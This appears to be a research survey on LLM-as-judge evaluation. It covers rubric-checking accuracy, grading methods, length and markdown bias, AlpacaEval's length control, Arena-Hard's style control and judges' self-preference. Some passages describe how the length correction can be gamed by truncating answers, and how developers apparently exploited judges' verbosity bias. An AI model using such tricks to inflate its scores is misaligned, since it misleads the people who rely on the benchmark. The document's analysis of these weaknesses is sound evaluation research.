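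Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports, 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding records, 89.4%. Human labelers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as a person, even though the labelers' own verdicts had helped determine those labels. Weaker judges fell much further behind on coding than on research reports. Qwen3.5-35B, for instance, scored 89.3% on research reports but 70.8% on coding records.

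These scores are far higher than those on RubricEval's hard subset, although the outputs are longer. The difference is partly due to newer models and partly to the choice of cases. Peng and colleagues didn't select criteria on which judges disagree, and they removed the roughly 6% that they considered ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check it against. RuVerBench therefore better shows how judges handle well-written criteria, while RubricEval better shows how they handle disputed ones.

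Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the remaining errors. The judge sometimes accepted partial evidence as sufficient, and sometimes added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain. Both could happen with the adult's rubric for "like I'm five", which asks whether the explanation covers both fiscal and monetary policy. A judge makes the first mistake if it passes an answer that mentions only the central bank. It makes the second if it fails the plain explanation for saying "the government can raise taxes" without using the term "fiscal policy", which a reader who wanted simple words probably wouldn't need.

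The leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, seldom made the same mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. Two of the three were also stricter on one kind of task than on the other. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict on research but lenient on coding, and Gemini was lenient on both.

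Peng and colleagues also tried telling the judge how strictly to read the criteria, much as IFEval has a strict and a loose check. One prompt required explicit and complete satisfaction, and another accepted equivalent wording. On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence is mixed, because Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models tested and its score changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's. The test also used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding cases, so some of these changes may be chance.

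Checking several criteria at once made little consistent difference on research reports. On coding records, every model tested lost accuracy when given four or five criteria in one call, often by 10 points or more. This supports Pan and colleagues' advice to separate the criteria, at least for long outputs, and the evidence uses human labels and cases that weren't selected to favour the result. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge also helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

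### Why a single rubric did best in RAND's comparison

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended work:

- *Single rubric*: one call, with the complete grading guide, returns one score.
- *List of items*: the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and the software adds up the results.
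- *Criteria decomposition*: a model splits the guide into weighted criteria.
- *Metaprompting*: a model rewrites the guide in more detail.
- *DSPy optimisation*: software searches for a better prompt, using artificial examples.

They tested these methods on school essays, on responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) and on two sets of biology tasks. Experts had already graded all the work. The measure is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. The results with GPT-4.1 as the judge were:

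| Method | Essays | HarmBench | BioTAQ (biology questions) | TwistDNA (agent records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| DSPy optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

An error of 0.038 on TwistDNA is about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. The single rubric was the best method on three of the four tests and nearly tied for best on the essays. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default.

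Their headline figure is a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single rubric. The baselines are two weaker judge models, GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model called Prometheus, which also used a single rubric. The reduction therefore measures the benefit of a stronger judge, not the single rubric's advantage over the other methods. The table gives a better comparison of the methods, and the gaps there are sometimes very small.

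Much of the apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues arises because they scored each verdict, while Dev and colleagues scored the total. Suppose an answer includes seven of ten required items. A judge that wrongly credits one missing item and overlooks one that is present still arrives at seven. Dev and colleagues would count no error, while Pan and colleagues would count two. A second judge that makes only one mistake arrives at six or eight, so it does worse on the total but better on the items. Whole-rubric grading can therefore produce accurate totals even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

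The criteria also came from different sources. In Dev and colleagues' decomposition, a model wrote the criteria and software set their weights using artificial examples, whereas Pan and colleagues used criteria that people had written or checked. The poor result on HarmBench may show only that Dev and colleagues' model split the guide badly. An expert's overall impression of an essay also isn't necessarily a sum of parts, so a judge that forms its own overall impression may have an advantage when grading essays.

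BioTAQ comes closest to a direct comparison, because its expert guides list between 1 and 22 items for each question. Checking the items one at a time reduced the error for the three smaller models, from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It slightly increased the error for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but with only 48 answers, these increases could easily be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria at once, and Pan and colleagues give a similar explanation.

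TwistDNA is harder to reconcile with the other findings. It consists of 70 long records of agents trying to order DNA, and all five judges did worse with the list of items than with the single rubric. But in Peng and colleagues' coding records, which are also long, judges did worse when they had to check several criteria together. The difference in measures may also explain this conflict. If a judge is slightly too lenient on every item, the errors add up in the total, while a judge that gives one overall score can choose a sensible number without getting each item right. Dev and colleagues withheld the TwistDNA rubric because of its sensitive biology, so outsiders can't check whether its points can be judged separately.

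A benchmark maker's choice depends on how the score will be used. A single rubric is cheaper and seems good enough if only the total matters. It is a poor choice for AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing rule, or for a developer who wants to know which instruction a model ignored. Dev and colleagues used five judges, all models without built-in reasoning, and left open whether the methods would rank the same way with reasoning models as judges.

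### Do overall verdicts follow the criteria?

Some benchmarks give the judge criteria but leave the final verdict to it, as WildBench does. The judge can then mark an answer down on every criterion and still prefer it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how closely verdicts follow the criteria, using prompts from Arena-Hard. Their judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. Feuer and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the overall verdict from the five criterion scores:

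o(i) = β₀ + β₁f₁(i) + … + β₅f₅(i) + ε(i)

Here o(i) is the overall verdict in comparison i, f₁ to f₅ are the criterion scores, the β values are weights that the software estimates, and ε(i) is whatever the criteria don't explain. If the verdict were always a fixed weighted average of the five scores, ε would be zero. They also tried a more flexible formula, which allows for curves and for interactions between criteria, and report the share of the variation in verdicts that it still couldn't explain:

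| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply their rubrics as instructed, but some of the unexplained variation may have other causes. They asked the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject, so correctness could rightly count for more in a mathematics problem than in a poem. A formula with the same weights for every prompt would count that as a departure from the criteria. The software also recorded a tie when it couldn't find a verdict in the judge's reply, so a judge with untidy formatting could appear to have ignored the rubric.

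But changing weights probably can't explain a figure of 90%. Feuer and colleagues also found that the scores for most pairs of criteria were highly correlated, often above 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If this holds within individual comparisons, the five scores usually favor the same answer and their weights hardly matter. Correlations this high are also odd. Better models may well be better at everything, but completeness and conciseness should conflict fairly often, since adding material makes an answer longer. A judge that gives nearly the same score for both may have formed a general impression first and then scored the criteria to match.

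Most of this variation disappears from the published results. Once Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Arena-Hard's final scores, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the differences between models. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. But averaging over hundreds of prompts is also a legitimate way to reduce random error, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily misleading. Even so, a reader who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the judge used the rubric. The study used four judges that were small or already old in 2025, and it tested only one benchmark and one set of criteria.

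### Whether more detailed instructions help

If judges partly rely on a general impression, describing the criteria in more detail might not change much. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, using eight datasets of summaries, stories, dialogues and solutions to problems that people had already scored. The first prompt only asked the judge to rate quality from 1 to 5. The second also named a criterion, such as "logicality". The third also defined the criterion and described what each score means, so that a story "full of absurd things" gets a 1.

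GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human scores was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full description, so the description added almost nothing to the name for this judge. With the full description, the correlation for the small Llama 3 8B rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium's fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo already understood words such as "coherence" much as the human scorers did. Another is that it made little use of the definition. Murugadoss and colleagues were concerned about the second possibility, so they also measured how predictable each text was to a model, without asking for a rating. On news summaries and a set of problem-solving tasks, predictability correlated better with the human scores than the models' ratings did under any of the three prompts. A judge might therefore do fairly well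 by favouring text that resembles its training data, whatever its instructions are. A definition that contradicts the word's usual meaning would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a judge that ignored it would give the same scores as before.

The verdicts may also have changed even though the correlations are nearly identical. Two sets of ratings can match human scores equally well and still disagree about particular answers. Similarly, Yorke's reruns of Arena-Hard gave similar totals even though many individual outcomes changed.

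Full descriptions did help with less familiar qualities. On the two story datasets, whose criteria include surprise, the average correlation rose from 0.262 to 0.318 on one and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the other. This makes the result easier to reconcile with RubricBench, where human-written rubrics raised judges' accuracy by much more. Murugadoss and colleagues' descriptions define general qualities that apply to every text in a dataset, and a capable model probably knows most of them already. RubricBench's criteria list what a response to one instruction must do, such as ask for a missing interest rate, and a judge is much less likely to come up with those requirements itself.

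## How length and formatting affect verdicts

A judge that relies partly on a general impression may respond to features of an answer it was not asked to grade. Length is the feature researchers have studied most. Zheng and colleagues use the term *verbosity bias* for a judge's tendency to favour a longer answer even when it is less clear, less accurate or otherwise worse than a shorter one.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether judges favor longer answers, using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased list was placed before the original, so an answer with five items now had ten. Each judge then compared the padded answer with the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 of 23 (8.7%).

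Hardly anyone who asks for a list wants every item twice, so these verdicts are plainly wrong. But such obvious repetition also makes the test crude, because longer answers usually add something new, such as an example or a caveat. A judge that detects a repeated list may still give too much credit for these additions.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Dubois and colleagues had six models answer AlpacaEval's instructions in the standard way, then with a request to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and then with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. Measured against its own standard answers, which are the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had nearly equal win rates with their standard answers, at 15.7% and 15.8%. Asking Claude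 for more detail raised its win rate to 24.4%, so adding that one sentence to its prompts would have put it well ahead of GPT-4's standard answers.

### Setting the length difference to zero

To calculate AlpacaEval's length-adjusted (or length-controlled) win rate, Dubois and colleagues first fit a formula that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the instruction:

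P(m preferred to b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t), turns any number t into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The first term is the difference in strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, d is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so extra length matters less as an answer grows. In the third term, γ_x is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values allow that difficulty to affect the two models differently.

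The software estimates the γ values from all the models' results together, then fits the remaining terms for each model separately. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the length-controlled win rate, it drops the length term and averages what is left over the 805 instructions:

controlled win rate = 100 × (1/805) × Σ logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

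Suppose the model term is −0.4, meaning the tested model is somewhat weaker than the baseline. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and the instruction term is 0.1. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The three terms add up to 0.31, which gives a 0.58 probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Removing the length term lowers the sum to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, so the tested model becomes the likely loser on this instruction. If its answer had been one standard deviation shorter instead, the uncorrected probability would have been 0.29, and the correction would have raised it to the same 0.43.

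The correction greatly reduced the effect of the added requests on GPT-4 Turbo, whose win rate now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. It did much less for some of the other models:

| Tested model | Win rate, concise to verbose | Gap (points) | Length-controlled, concise to verbose | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
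| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the variation between the three styles of answer fell from 25% to 10%. They measure it relative to each model's score, and the scores went up, so a gap of the same size in points counts for less. The remaining variation isn't necessarily a failure of the method, because a model told to be as concise as possible may leave out things that readers want, and a fair judge would mark it down for that.

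On the leaderboard of March 2024, the correction mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers. GPT-4's answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, a small open model, wrote the longest answers among the leaders. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, perhaps by choosing training methods that scored well on AlpacaEval.

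The correction can also be exploited by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they aren't much better than the baseline's. The shortened answers lose, but the regression attributes the losses to their length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty that discourages large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first. This reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The exploit works because cutting an answer changes both its length and its content, and a regression on verdicts can't fully separate the two effects.

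### Style control in Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's style control extends the idea to formatting. Li and colleagues measure four features of each answer: its length in tokens, and how densely it uses headers, bold text and lists in markdown, the markup that chat sites display as formatting. They add the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(m beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_m − β_b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

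The β values are still the models' strengths. Each z is the difference on one feature, and its γ (unrelated to the difficulty term in AlpacaEval's formula) is that feature's weight. The software jointly fits the strengths and weights to the judge's verdicts, and the controlled score uses only the strengths.

Li and colleagues compute the length feature as (length_m − length_b) / (length_m + length_b), before a final rescaling. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 therefore gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both as a difference of 20. Li and colleagues' version makes more sense here, because nobody is likely to notice 20 extra tokens in an answer of 500. They also use the same weights for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each. Length was the most influential of their four features.

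To test the control, they gave three models an extra standing instruction and ran the benchmark again. These are the scores for two of them:

| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, before control | After control | Gemini 1.5 Flash, before control | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Explain with as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
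| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 |

Asking for detail lengthened Llama's average answer from 606 tokens to 834 and raised its score by 9 points. After style control, the detailed answers scored about 2 points below the ordinary ones. None of the added instructions improved any of the three models' controlled scores, and Li and colleagues conclude that manipulating length or markdown can't game these scores. Four one-line instructions are limited support for such a strong conclusion, because a developer who trains a model on a judge's preferences has many more ways to satisfy them.

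The markdown results also suggest that the control can overcorrect. Telling Llama to use as much markdown as possible barely changed its raw score, yet left it almost 7 points behind after control. The weights reflect how formatting affected verdicts across all the models, so a model can lose points for formatting that barely helped it. The control seems to undercorrect for Gemini. Banning markdown lowered its raw score by 17 points, and the control restored only a few of them. Gemini's answers without markdown were also about a fifth shorter, so they may have been worse in ways the four features don't measure.

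### Style beyond length and markdown

Tone is one thing these controls leave out. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined it in an earlier study than the one on whether verdicts follow their criteria. They used the same five criteria and overall verdict, and didn't tell the judge how much each criterion should count. They then calculated how closely the tested models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic:

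| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues infer that judges reweight the criteria, favouring style and completeness and almost ignoring conciseness. They use this to explain how a small model based on Llama 3 8B could rank above GPT-4 with answers they describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite.

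The figure for style is too close to 1 to be a convincing measure of its weight. "Style" is the vaguest of the five words, so a judge may repeat its general impression there, even if correctness decided the verdict. The result for conciseness is more informative. The judges evidently distinguished concise models from others, since the conciseness scores differ from the rest, but being concise helped a model little.

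In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the top-scoring model's answers in four ways and measured what share of its score it lost with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Making the answers repetitive and bland reduced the score by 8%, and changing one important fact in each answer reduced it by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible reduced it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%.

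These figures don't show that the judge gives tone more weight than accuracy. GPT-4o mini may well have missed many of the altered facts, especially when the rest of the answer was correct, and a judge can't penalise an error it doesn't detect. An irritating tone is also a more severe change than one false statement because it affects every sentence, and most users would probably object to it. The loss from compression is harder to justify, because the model that rewrote the answers was told not to remove any factual claims, so the short versions should have contained the same information. But extreme compression can make a text hard to read, and the study didn't ask people whether they liked the results.

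Feuer and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard scores with results on benchmarks that have answer keys. Training one model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers more than doubled its Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8. Its average on instruction-following benchmarks rose only from 36.6 to 38.5, within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. A second model's Arena-Hard score rose from 9.2 to 13.8 after the same kind of training, while its instruction-following average fell by 2 points. Benchmarks with answer keys leave out the open-ended requests for which Arena-Hard uses a judge, so the training may have improved something they don't cover. A developer who saw only the Arena-Hard scores could easily conclude that both models had become better at following instructions, but the benchmarks with answer keys provide no clear evidence of that.

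### Two measurements of newer judges

Studies of newer judges disagree about whether length still matters. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was highest for GPT-4o mini, at 0.0103. They conclude that verbosity has become much less of a practical concern over the past two generations of models.

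Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, constructed pairs of answers instead. In 50 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call these ties, so the score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Other pairs presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Norman and colleagues had tested all five of Soumik's judges too:

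| Judge | Length correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for expanded answer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama's score of +0.44 means that, if it never called a tie, it chose the longer answer 72% of the time. Its correlation in the other study is near zero. The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of pairs. MT-Bench answers differ in many ways, and a judge with a clear reason to prefer one may give little weight to length. When the content is the same, the judge has little besides length and formatting to choose by. A correlation near zero can also result from opposite tendencies that cancel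 out, such as rewarding length in explanations and penalizing it in simple factual answers.

Norman and colleagues' evidence that the problem has declined is weaker than their evidence that it is small on MT-Bench. They tested no judges from 2023, and the older studies they cite for comparison used different measures. They warn that they used only one prompt, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off.

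In Soumik's results, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net difference of two, so neither shows a clear preference for shorter answers. One of the paper's summary claims is still that every judge prefers the shorter answer. The corrected figures contradict this claim, which seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused length with position.

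Soumik's study also included a separate set of 25 pairs, each containing a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. They can therefore recognise when extra length adds something, but three of them also reward it when it adds very little.

Judges that work with images and audio show the same preference. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers about images were more easily swayed by a wordier version of the same answer than by the order of the answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), models judging recorded speech favoured the longer of two responses that had received equal ratings. This hardly affected the ranking of the tested models, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the preference didn't benefit any particular model.

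### When the judge is wrong to prefer length

Length should affect the verdict when the instruction specifies it, so not all of this is "bias". The WildBench user asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit. If one model writes 1,300 words and the other 600, a judge should count that in favour of the longer essay. When an IFEval prompt requires fewer than 487 words, a judge should favour a response that stays under the limit over one that exceeds it.

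Length control does not distinguish between length the user asked for and length they didn't. In AlpacaEval's formula, φ can differ between models but is the same for every instruction. If a model usually benefits from writing more, the formula discounts its long answers even when the user asked for a long one. When the user wanted a short answer and got one, the formula raises the model's predicted chance of winning, as though the judge had penalized the answer for being short. Style control has the same limitation with formatting. It adjusts for headings in the same way whether the user asked for them or plans to paste the answer into a plain-text email.

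The length-controlled win rate replaces each verdict with a prediction from the model's strength and the instruction's difficulty, rather than correcting the verdict itself. For a given model, two equally difficult instructions receive the same prediction, even if one asks for a single sentence and the other for a detailed report. The controlled figures therefore can't show whether a model respected a particular request for detail or brevity, though this matters little for a leaderboard if few instructions specify a length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people want to compare answers as if they had the same length.

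People share some of these preferences. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't control for length and style because they had found that humans had similar preferences. They changed their minds after model developers began competing on the leaderboard, where they could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which rich formatting influenced human judges as well as models.

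The size of the preference may differ between people and judges, though. On 30 of Soumik's formatting pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the largest gap between a judge and the annotators' average is 40 points.

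If a benchmark is meant to predict which answer people will choose, a judge should favor length as much as they do. If the score is meant to show whether an answer did what the instruction asked, agreement with people isn't enough, because a long answer can impress them too. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, systematically preferred long answers even when the long answer was wrong and the short one correct. That preference would be a mistake even if many human voters shared it.

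A judge is clearly wrong to prefer the padded lists in Zheng and colleagues' test. It is also wrong if it rewards length that the instruction rules out. Soumik's expanded answers are less clear-cut. They contain no new facts, but a beginner might find a slower explanation easier to follow, and would then be right not to call the pair a tie.

Most AlpacaEval instructions don't specify how long the answer should be. A judge that prefers the longer answer to "How did US states get their names?" is in effect guessing that the person wanted a thorough account, which the question neither requires nor rules out. The length adjustment replaces that guess with the assumption that the baseline's answer was the right length for a fair comparison, so it doesn't establish what the person wanted either.

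A more direct test would keep the two answers the same and change the instruction. Suppose a judge compares two accurate explanations of inflation, one of 60 words and one of 300, under three instructions: "Explain inflation in a short paragraph", "Explain inflation in detail" and "Explain inflation". If it chooses the long answer all three times, it is ignoring the request for a short paragraph. If it chooses the short answer for the first instruction and the long one for the second, it can take account of length when the instruction mentions it. Its choice for the third would still be a guess about what the user wanted, which only the user could confirm.

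## Judges that favour their own answers and those of similar models

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Benchmarks hide the names of the tested models, but one of the answers may come from the judge model itself. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing the win rates that judges and people gave six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher.

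Zheng and colleagues nevertheless drew no conclusion about whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, the judges that did also favoured some other models, and the differences were small given the amount of data. A controlled test would have needed the same answer written in two models' styles, and the researchers saw no easy way to imitate another model's style without changing the answer's quality.

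### Four explanations for one verdict

Suppose a judge model answered a "like I'm five" request with the story about toy cars, and now prefers that story to another model's plain explanation. It may recognise its own work, or it may favour familiar wording without recognising the story as its own. The story may really be the better answer. Or the model may have taken the explanation to be for an actual child, both when answering and when grading. In that case it would prefer anyone's toy-car story, and any mistake comes from how it reads the instruction.

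Each pair of explanations needs a different comparison to tell them apart:

| Explanations | Comparison that separates them |
|---|---|
| Recognition or familiar wording | The judge's own answers and other models' answers that it finds equally predictable |
| Recognition or better quality | Cases in which an answer key shows that the judge's own answer is worse |
| Familiar wording or better quality | One answer in two wordings, with the same content |
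| Recognition or a shared reading | Another model's answer, based on the judge's reading |
| Familiar wording or a shared reading | Two answers by the judge model, one for each reading |
| Better quality or a shared reading | A ruling from the instruction writer on which reading they meant |

Researchers have mostly studied quality, recognition and wording as reasons why judges favour their own answers and those of similar models. None of the experiments below deliberately varied how the instruction was interpreted, so a shared interpretation between the judge and the answering model could still explain several of their results.

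### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates answer quality from bias by using tasks with answer keys. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and short programs. The researchers then looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.57% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

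Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. The first figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a model is right in 95 out of 100 such pairs, it can make justified choices 95% of the time by always choosing itself, without reading the answers. The second figure is more worrying, but it has a problem too, because a model that answered a question wrongly probably can't grade answers to it well either, whoever wrote them.

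Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They start with a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's, and record the probability that the judge chooses its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with answers from other models that are also worse than the reference, and record the probability again:

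excess preference = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference was still there when the judge was no longer grading itself, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The average hides large differences between judges, as these results on AlpacaEval's instructions show:

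| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model chose almost at random and treated its own poor answers the same way as other models' poor answers, so its frequent choice of its own is not evidence of strong self-preference. The larger Qwen models chose their own poor answers less often, but about half of these errors by the 32B model were specific to its own answers.

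Even this excess may not be favouritism. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so a majority of three other models decided which answers were worse. Suppose those three favoured a plain explanation of inflation and marked down the judge's toy-car story. The substitute answer might be a muddled plain explanation, which they also marked down. A judge that reads the request literally would prefer its own story to the reference, but would not prefer the muddled explanation to the reference, and the test would record this as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their test using only substitutes that had the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent but noisier. That check works well when the answer is a number or a letter, but it is much harder to apply to a travel blog post.

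### Self-preference with written criteria

A rubric might be expected to help, because the judge no longer has to choose between its own answer and a rival's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that served as both judges and tested models. They gave the judge one criterion at a time and looked at criteria that an answer had failed. Their measure compares how often the judge wrongly passes these failures:

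ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated. On IFEval, whose program supplies the correct verdicts, the largest judges from each developer had these results:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio (95% interval) |
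|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% | 70.6% | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) |

Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that objective criteria don't prevent self-preference. The evidence on IFEval is weak, since only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's figure is based on its wrongly passing 7 of its own 32 failures. The bigger problem in the table is leniency towards all models. Gemma passed almost nine out of ten failures by unrelated models, on instructions as simple as a ban on commas. The prompt asked for only a verdict, which probably made counting words or sentences harder for models that don't reason first.

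The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where each criterion was a test that the program had to pass. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. Some of this gap must be because models that program well make subtler mistakes. But on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's. A model that misunderstood the problem when it wrote the program may well misunderstand it again when grading, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 recognised its own code.

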